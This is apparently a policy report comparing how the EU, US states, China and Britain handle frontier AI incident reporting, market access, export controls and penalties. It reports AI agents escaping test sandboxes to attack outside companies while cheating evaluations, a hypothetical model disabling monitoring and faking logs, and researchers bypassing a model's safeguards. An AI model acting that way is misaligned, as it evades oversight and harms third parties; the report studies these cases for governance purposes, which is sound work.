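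An event can also be reportable in California but not in the EU. Suppose Model B switches off a monitoring tool during ordinary coding work inside the company and writes a false log entry to hide it. Nobody is harmed, so the event fits none of the EU categories. In California it is reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies weaknesses that the two laws share. It develops eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

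Harm that builds up across many cases was harder to classify. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok were producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as moderately severe, but the episode as a whole was plainly worse. Neither law requires developers to combine such cases, whereas EU financial rules require banks to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.

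Some harms have no beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track such rates and report an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. If the agreed limit were 0.1%, the developer would report when the rate passed it, without having to prove that its chatbot had caused any one person's illness. But companies measure these problems differently, and one that looked less carefully would report a lower rate.

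The ten cases show how a definition can miss serious harm, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the cases and judged the results themselves, and they applied their own criteria rather than the two laws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on an evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls the incident the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems.

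In the EU, the closest category is the Code's serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so it would have had five days to tell the AI Office after learning that its models were involved. That deadline might not apply, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. The exclusion would not cover Sol if the version under test was part of the broad GPT-5.6 release on 9 July, but it could cover the second model if that model was not yet on the market. It is also unclear whether the breach was "serious", which would depend on what the models reached and how long Hugging Face took to recover.

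The AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly than the Code does. The Act's definition requires an outcome such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, so a company that had not signed the Code would have had a better argument for not reporting.

California's first three categories do not seem to apply, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, which leaves only deception. Escaping from a test environment subverts the developer's controls, but a model can do that without deceiving anyone. Cheating on an evaluation looks more like deception. The exception for tests would apply only if OpenAI had designed this test to provoke such behaviour, which is doubtful because the models were trying to cheat.

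An unsupervised attack on a real company is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But the category covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and outsiders do not know whether both models qualify. On balance, reporting would have been prudent. The report would have been due at the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. California keeps these reports confidential, so the absence of a published report does not show whether OpenAI sent one.

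New York's and Illinois's duties had not yet taken effect. The same attack in 2027 would raise the same questions about deception, and they would have to be answered within three days. No AI-specific duty applied in Britain, and China's rules would apply only if the attack had harmed networks there. Hugging Face may have had its own duties. For instance, if the attack exposed Europeans' personal data, the company would normally have had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority.

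The attack began during a test. Schwab and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute also published accounts that month of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. The reporting duties fall on developers, so if an outside tester sees an incident first, the developer may not know it has anything to report.

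### When the clock starts

A short deadline has little effect if the developer can decide when it begins. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Under the New York governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Code's periods start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident.

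Suppose a customer tells Model B's developer on day 0 that a factory worker has died near a machine run by a Model B agent. On day 7, engineers find logs suggesting that the agent had escaped its restrictions. On day 21, an internal review concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

| Regime | Likely start | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Day 7 | Day 10 |
| EU Code | Day 7 | Day 17 |
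| California | Day 7 or day 21 | Day 22 or day 36 |
| New York, on the memo's wording | Day 21 | Day 24 |

New York's 72 hours could therefore end later than California's 15 days. A slow review would push New York's deadline back further, and a developer worried about liability has a reason not to hurry. Illinois's wording is better because it ties the deadline to what the developer knew, which investigators can check against dated logs and messages. If the agent were still running machines in other factories, the 24-hour rule would probably apply in all three states.

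Developers know least about models that other people have altered, so the New York memo lets a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unrelated company has modified its model. If the model's weights are public, the developer may never hear of an incident.

### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report them, although California's deception category comes close. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries partly by whether they explicitly cover near misses.

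Suppose Model B gives a user substantial help with a chemical weapon, and the police arrest the user before anyone is hurt. This would be a very clear warning to the developer, but it would not count as a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in the US states. A Code signatory would probably have to update its model report. Elsewhere, the developer could fix the filter without reporting what happened.

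If thieves copied Model B's weights, the Code would require a report within five days. California's SB 53 would require one only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. The developer would probably not see such harm, because the thieves would run the model on their own computers. Gomez and colleagues quote a definition that adds property damage, but it comes from SB 53's whistleblower section, not from the part on reports to the state.

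Public health authorities solved a similar problem by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI assistance with weapons, theft of model weights and loss of control should also automatically trigger a report.

A requirement to report stolen weights is the easiest of these to justify, because thefts should be rare and companies will usually know when one has happened. Weapons assistance needs a tighter definition. A popular chatbot may refuse thousands of alarming requests a day, and a regulator that received them all would struggle to find the few that mattered. A workable rule might cover only cases in which every safeguard failed and the user received real help. Someone would still have to establish what the model contributed. One of the ten test cases was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, and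 the researchers excluded it under their criteria because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

### Different accounts of the same event

The factory death would produce at least four official reports over about two weeks, or possibly longer. The Illinois report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. New York's form is much the same but also records whether the incident involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The AI Office eventually gets a full analysis of the cause.

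A developer's reports to different regulators can conflict even if each is honest. On day 10, the developer might tell Illinois that a faulty sensor was the likely cause, and on day 17 tell the AI Office that the agent had ignored an instruction to stop. Illinois allows but does not require the developer to amend its report, so the sensor explanation could stay on file. Each regulator might then ask for different corrections.

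Officials are poorly placed to connect incident reports sent to different authorities. Illinois can pass its reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no duty to compare them with California's. The EU has a similar problem. When its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the company responsible for a high-risk product will report serious incidents to a national authority, while the developer of the underlying model reports to the AI Office. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports.

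The public will see only totals, in anonymised summaries. California's first is due in 2027, according to CalMatters (2025), and Illinois's is due by January 2029. If each state counted the factory death, anyone adding up the states' figures would count it several times. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent this, and would also let officials in one state ask officials in another what the developer had told them.

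## Offering a model across borders or holding it back

A developer owes duties in a foreign jurisdiction only if it has some connection to that place. The EU's duties apply when a developer offers a model on the market there, and China's apply when it offers one to the public. The US state laws are less explicit about what connection they require. A developer can avoid most duties by staying out of a market, and several companies have held products back from Europe, though seldom for reasons involving safety testing.

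### What connects a foreign developer to each regime

#### The European Union

A provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has the same duties wherever it is based, under Article 2 of the AI Act (as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Guidelines issued in July by the European Commission (2025) list nine ways to place a model on the market, including through a download, a cloud service, a web chatbot, a phone app or an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The offer can be free, but it must be part of a commercial activity.

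A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the required documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. It doesn't run any tests, but it gives officials a contact in the EU.

A model can also enter the EU inside another company's product. For example, Model B's developer might sell the model only to a Korean phone maker, which builds it into an assistant and sells the phones in France. Under the guidelines, this places Model B on the EU market and makes its developer the provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover use in other firms' products. If the phone maker sold the phones in France anyway, it would become the model's provider and would have to arrange the safety tests.

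#### The US states

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained and its revenue, regardless of where it is based. New York's original RAISE bill explicitly covered models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Illinois requires a disclosure statement for running a frontier model in the state.

General US law fills some of the gap in California. Courts there presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct wholly outside the state, and they can hear a case only if the company has a connection to California. A Chinese developer would probably have that connection if it sold access to Californians, but probably not if it served only customers in Asia, even if its model were larger than Model B.

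Companies elsewhere can object that California is regulating the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. A state can generally set conditions for what companies sell within its borders, even if they then change their practices everywhere.

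#### China

The Interim Measures apply to services that the public uses in China, so a company can't avoid them by running its chatbot from Singapore. Article 20 lets the CAC have other authorities take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice means blocking it. China can therefore stop most people from using the service without needing a local representative or a court judgment.

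A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on a foreign open model has to file the chatbot like any other provider. But the February 2024 security requirements limited providers to foundation models that had also been filed, which ruled out most foreign ones.

### Open weights and internal models

#### Weights that anyone can download

When a developer uploads a model's weights to a public repository, the EU guidelines treat the developer, not the company that runs the repository, as the provider. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, including preparing technical documentation and appointing an EU representative. The exemption applies only if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model. A model does not qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires firms with very many users to obtain an extra licence.

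Models with systemic risk don't get this relief. If Model A's developer published its weights, it would have to carry out the full risk assessment and appoint a representative. If it instead published the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would normally have to do neither, but it would still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

In California, posting Model B's weights would count as deploying it, so the transparency report would be due by then. But California would struggle to enforce this duty against a foreign developer with no business in the state. A local company that only hosted the model would not be a frontier developer.

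#### A Chinese model on a European server

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model as large as Model B, and a Dutch company offers the model to customers from its own servers. The laboratory is the provider if it made the download available in the EU, and the Dutch company does not take over the model duties just by hosting an unmodified copy.

If the laboratory's licence clearly excludes the EU, a Dutch company that builds the model into a chatbot would instead be the provider under the guidelines. It would need to test for systemic risks without knowing much about the training data, and perhaps without the money for a trial with human novices. The guidelines are less clear about a company that offers only the model on its own, because their rule concerns firms that integrate a model into a system.

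The Dutch company could also challenge the rule. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has one developed, and the company did neither. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some European companies already use Chinese models. Zhang Ying reports in *Internet Law Review* (2026) that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud to put Qwen models into its product-management software, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by moving to DeepSeek-V3. According to EuroProspects, 88% of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU and 12% disclose basic training data. Those figures predate enforcement and concern training data, so they don't show how many of the models needed systemic-risk tests or went without them.

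#### A model that never leaves the company

The AI Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the research exclusion described earlier applies only if a model has no other use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Model B would count if its developer used it to reject job applicants in Germany. It is much less clear whether using it to write code for the company's other products would count as "essential".

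The AI Office is now testing this boundary. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, describes information requests about two incidents from the summer, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents inside laboratories.

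When journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the Act doesn't apply, a developer could cause serious harm in Europe with a model it had never offered there and have no obligations to the AI Office under the model rules.

### When developers hold a model back

Companies that delay a European release often blame regulation in general. For each case, the table lists the company's stated reasons and the best-supported explanation separately, starting with the most recent.

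| Case | Stated reason | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 not given to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, September 2026 | None | Probably US government pressure |
| EU bodies wait for Mythos 5, June to September 2026 | Security, then the US export directive | The same |
| Anthropic bars companies under Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, September 2025 | Legal and security risks | Security, and rivalry with China |
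| Meta withholds image-capable Llama models from EU developers, 2024 and 2025 | Unpredictable EU regulation | Mainly data protection |
| Apple delays its AI features in the EU until spring 2025 | EU competition law | Competition law, although Apple later launched without a change in it |
| Google launches its Bard chatbot in the EU months late, 2023 | Talks with regulators | Data protection, which the Irish regulator had raised |

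None of these cases is good evidence that testing duties keep frontier models out of a market. But the record is incomplete, because a company that decides against a launch may never announce it. The AI Office has also only been able to fine model providers since August 2026, so the strongest incentive to stay out of the EU market is new.

Meta's case shows why a developer's stated reason for withholding a model needs checking. In 2024, Meta offered its text-only Llama 3.1 model in the EU, although training it had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. The image-capable models it withheld a few months later were far smaller. If Meta had wanted to avoid testing duties, it would have held back the large text model first. Data protection is a more likely explanation, since the Irish regulator had recently asked Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans'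 posts.

Meta's licence still let Europeans use other firms' products that contained the withheld models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, Meta would probably still be the provider despite this partial exclusion, because an exclusion must cover those products too.

#### Keeping models from British testers

A developer can also release a model in a country without first giving that country's testers access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that the British institute had not received before launch. Comparable US organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

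Later that month, the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, for the second time in a month, Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

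Official pressure is therefore the most likely explanation for Mythos 5.1 as well, although OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra around the same time, which suggests that the government had not yet given a general instruction. Britain has no testing duty, so that cannot explain the decision. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a worrying precedent and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. If that is right, users outside Britain also lose a useful check when the institute doesn't test a model.

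### The US export directive of June 2026

The developer's own government caused the most abrupt loss of access in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department on 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time.

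According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United States. It did not ban the models outright. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a definition of "foreign person" that includes companies and other bodies incorporated abroad but excludes lawful residents, although news reports often describe the requirement as a bar on non-citizens.

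Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) quotes the letter's finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 so far, and that the company was still working with the government to restore access for international partners.

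#### The evidence behind the directive

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the single working attack in the report. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it was right to make the comparison, because cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 gives little protection if they can get the same help elsewhere.

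Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and set out in statute. The directive had no published test for Fable 5 to pass.

#### The effect on foreign testers

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Together, the institute, the US government, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours on the testing, and none of them found a method that bypassed the safeguards broadly. The terms of the later directive covered foreign government testers, and the shutdown would have stopped any further tests on the public version.

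The EU had less access to lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the directive ended the arrangement within days. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

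A longer directive would conflict directly with the EU Code. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to released models, and some of them will be European. If US law forbade that access while the model stayed on sale in Europe through licences for particular customers, the developer could comply with both only by finding enough American evaluators or withdrawing the model.

#### Whether using a model counts as an export

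Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel and cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked that power.

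The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities this way by sending it millions of questions, without seeing its weights. According to Harvard Law Review, the reply is weak because the export rules do not treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

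Members of Congress asked the department in a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a week later the government had withdrawn the directive. It is therefore still unclear to developers whether the government can issue such a directive again.

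### Market size and the cost of access

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies would rather adopt one strict standard everywhere than lose European customers. Frontier testing rules can easily spread this way, because a developer that has run a novice trial on Model B for the EU can reuse the result in California at almost no extra cost. Chinese content rules spread less easily, because a developer can train a separate version for China.

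A developer's incentive to stay in a market depends on how much it earns there. If Model B brings in $200 million of profit a year from the EU, and the additional tests and paperwork cost $10 million, leaving would be a poor decision. A developer that gives its weights away has no such income to lose, and may be able to exclude the EU with one sentence in its licence. Strict rules are therefore more likely to deprive Europeans of free open models than of paid ones, and the burden of complying could then pass to European companies that use the open models anyway.

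Zhang Ying reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the EU's separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer did. That code doesn't cover dangerous capabilities, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that the size of the EU market hasn't yet led Chinese developers to accept European codes.

The claim that strict testing rules reduce users' access is still mostly a prediction, whereas the June directive did cut users off. In response, a University of Surrey paper (2026) urges governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Some European companies have chosen Chinese open models, which nobody can switch off once a company has a copy, but these companies often know less about how the developer tested the model. They may not be able to count on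 future versions either. Zhang Ying warns that expansion in Europe could lead Beijing to restrict exports of its own frontier weights.

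## What happens when a duty is breached

If Model B's developer skips its novice trial or misreports the result, the consequences depend on which jurisdiction imposed the duty. The European Commission can examine the model, have it taken off the market and fine the company. In the United States, a state Attorney General can sue for a penalty, though the amount would be very small for a large developer. Chinese regulators can shut down a service, while Britain has no testing duty to enforce.

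| Regime | Enforcer | Penalty | For a developer with $2 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | European Commission, through the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $60 million |
| California | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for one violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $3 million for one repeat violation |
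| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney General | Civil penalties, including $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement | $365,000 for a year without a statement |
| China | CAC, police and other ministries | Up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law | About $1.4 million |
| UK | None | None | None |

### The European Union

The AI Office normally begins with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

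#### Questions and evaluations

Next, the Commission can formally request the documentation a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission can send another request, and the company can be fined if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

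If the developer tells the AI Office that Model B raised novices' success by 5 percentage points, and a university later measures a gain of 25 points, the Office could test the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when the Office has gathered too little information to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

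*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging, so that the company can't see which questions the evaluators ask.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A firm that Model B's developer paid to test the model before release would therefore be a poor choice. EU law thus already lets a regulator choose the evaluator, but only after the regulator has decided to investigate.

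#### Measures against the model

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative. It can ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses any of these requests.

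The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to test. If the developer never ran the biology trial, the Commission could fine it or evaluate Model B itself, but Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission order the missing trial. The developer would probably offer to run the trial to end the case. If a developer commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and reopen the case if the developer breaks it.

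All this could take months, so the July regulation adds a faster route. If a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the Commission finds an apparent breach, it can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The AI Office does not approve models before release, but it could use this power to stop a launch if a model report alarmed it.

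#### Fines

The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the EU AI Act's rules, gives bad information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. *Article 101* requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take account of any commitments made under a code of practice.

The maximum fine for Model B's developer is $60 million, which is 3% of its $2 billion turnover. The alternative limit of €15 million sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

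Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it stops. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten.

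### The US states

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The office would probably start with the developer's published framework and transparency report, then use its general investigative powers to demand the unredacted versions, test records and internal messages. If it found a breach, it could negotiate a settlement or ask a court for a penalty that reflects the severity of the violation, up to $1 million.

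SB 53's penalty section applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

The law doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If the developer promised four trials before releasing Model B and ran none, the state could argue that it committed four violations and owed up to $4 million. The developer would reply that it broke one promise, to complete its assessment, and owed at most $1 million. The state's argument would be stronger if the developer's framework listed its commitments separately and numbered them.

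SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to block or recall a model. California's general unfair competition law might support an injunction, but the state would have to persuade a court to apply it to a frontier model, perhaps for the first time.

New York's Attorney General will also enforce the RAISE Act through the courts. The governor's amendments cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

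In Illinois, the penalty for going a full year without a disclosure statement is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. It may still get companies to file, since filing is easy and they gain little by refusing.

### China

Chinese regulators usually begin by summoning the provider or ordering it to correct the problem. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, they apply the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly and set a deadline for corrections. If the provider refuses to make them, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service.

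China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the fines. Regulators can now fine a company up to 10 million yuan if it fails to stop the spread of prohibited content and the consequences are especially serious. They can also close its website or app, revoke its business licence, and fine the managers responsible.

Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million, far below the EU maximum. But a developer whose chatbot leaked personal data could also be in breach of the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of the previous year's turnover. The law does not specify whether this means worldwide turnover. If regulators interpreted it that way, the example developer could owe up to $100 million.

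App stores do much of the enforcement against unfiled services. They can remove an app within hours, and a developer without a filing number has few grounds to contest the removal.

### The United Kingdom and the US federal government

A developer faces no penalty for declining a test by Britain's AI Security Institute or by CAISI in the United States. Each body can only offer less help in return or express disappointment. The US government has other ways to apply pressure, as the export directive against Anthropic showed, but that directive was not a penalty for breaching a testing duty.

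### Why the maximum fine says little about the pressure on a company

The size of the largest fine matters less than the chance of paying it and the profit from breaking the rule. Suppose Model B would earn $1 million a day, and its developer gains $28 million by skipping four weeks of outside testing that its framework promises and releasing early. California's maximum fine for one violation would take back $1 million of that, even if the developer were certain to be caught. The EU's $60 million would outweigh the gain only if the chance of paying the full amount were above about 47% (28/60). Regulators seldom impose the maximum for a first breach, so the real deterrent is weaker.

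Losing access to a market can cost a provider more than any fine. If Model B earns $200 million a year in the EU, withdrawing it for about 110 days would cost as much as the largest possible fine. In China, a provider whose chatbot is suspended also loses revenue, and its users may move to a competitor before the chatbot returns.

The speed of enforcement also matters. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier model may be out of date in half that time. A fine imposed after the model has been replaced can still deter later breaches, but it comes too late to protect anyone from the first one.

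Some consequences of a breach are not set out in any statute. A proven false statement about biological risk could frighten business customers, support private lawsuits and make officials more suspicious of the company's next report. These consequences probably matter more to a company that sells to banks and governments than to one that releases its model weights for free. They also depend on the breach becoming public.

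### Enforcement so far

#### The AI Office's first requests

Reports differ on when the AI Office sent its first requests and how many companies received them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, writes that more than 30 companies were sent questions about safety, security and copyright on 1 September. But in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests had gone out that week. That fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. The 1 September date probably comes from a wave of press coverage that day, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

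According to Euractiv, more than 30 firms received questions about copyright, while the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name those developers. She said the Commission had left others out because it was already in close contact with them.

The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. The Office therefore asked about several of the Code's central requirements within a month of gaining its powers.

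In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, described earlier, about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Virkkunen did not name the companies in public. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she told the Act's scientific panel that the requests covered whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, whose Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If the Act's research exclusion covers such tests, the Commission may be able to request information about them but struggle to penalise what it finds.

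The Commission's only publicly known steps by early December 2026 were requests for information. It had announced no fine and no withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

#### Whether the AI Office is too slow or too small

Critics can point to a year in which companies had duties that the Office could not enforce. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of their training data. Smaller providers had been more forthcoming. This suggests that friendly dialogue had limited effect on the companies that mattered most. However, the Office sent its first formal requests only three weeks after gaining its powers, which is quick for a European regulator.

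The AI Office's staffing is a more serious concern. Stan puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two counts may cover different dates or slightly different teams.

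If each evaluation took six people two months, 36 people could complete 36 evaluations a year, but only if none of them spent time reading model reports, handling incidents or negotiating with companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

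Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The scientific panel's 60 members can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation. The panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. But only Commission officials can see a case through to completion, and the companies they investigate can afford far more lawyers.

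#### An allegation under SB 53

In the best-known public allegation under California's law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high. The group argued that, at that rating, the framework required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

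OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and it said it had no evidence that this one could. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

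Outsiders could compare OpenAI's promise with its release because the law required the company to publish its framework, which is one argument for the law. But the dispute also shows that a developer benefits from unclear drafting, since a court would have to decide what the sentence meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it.

#### Removals in China

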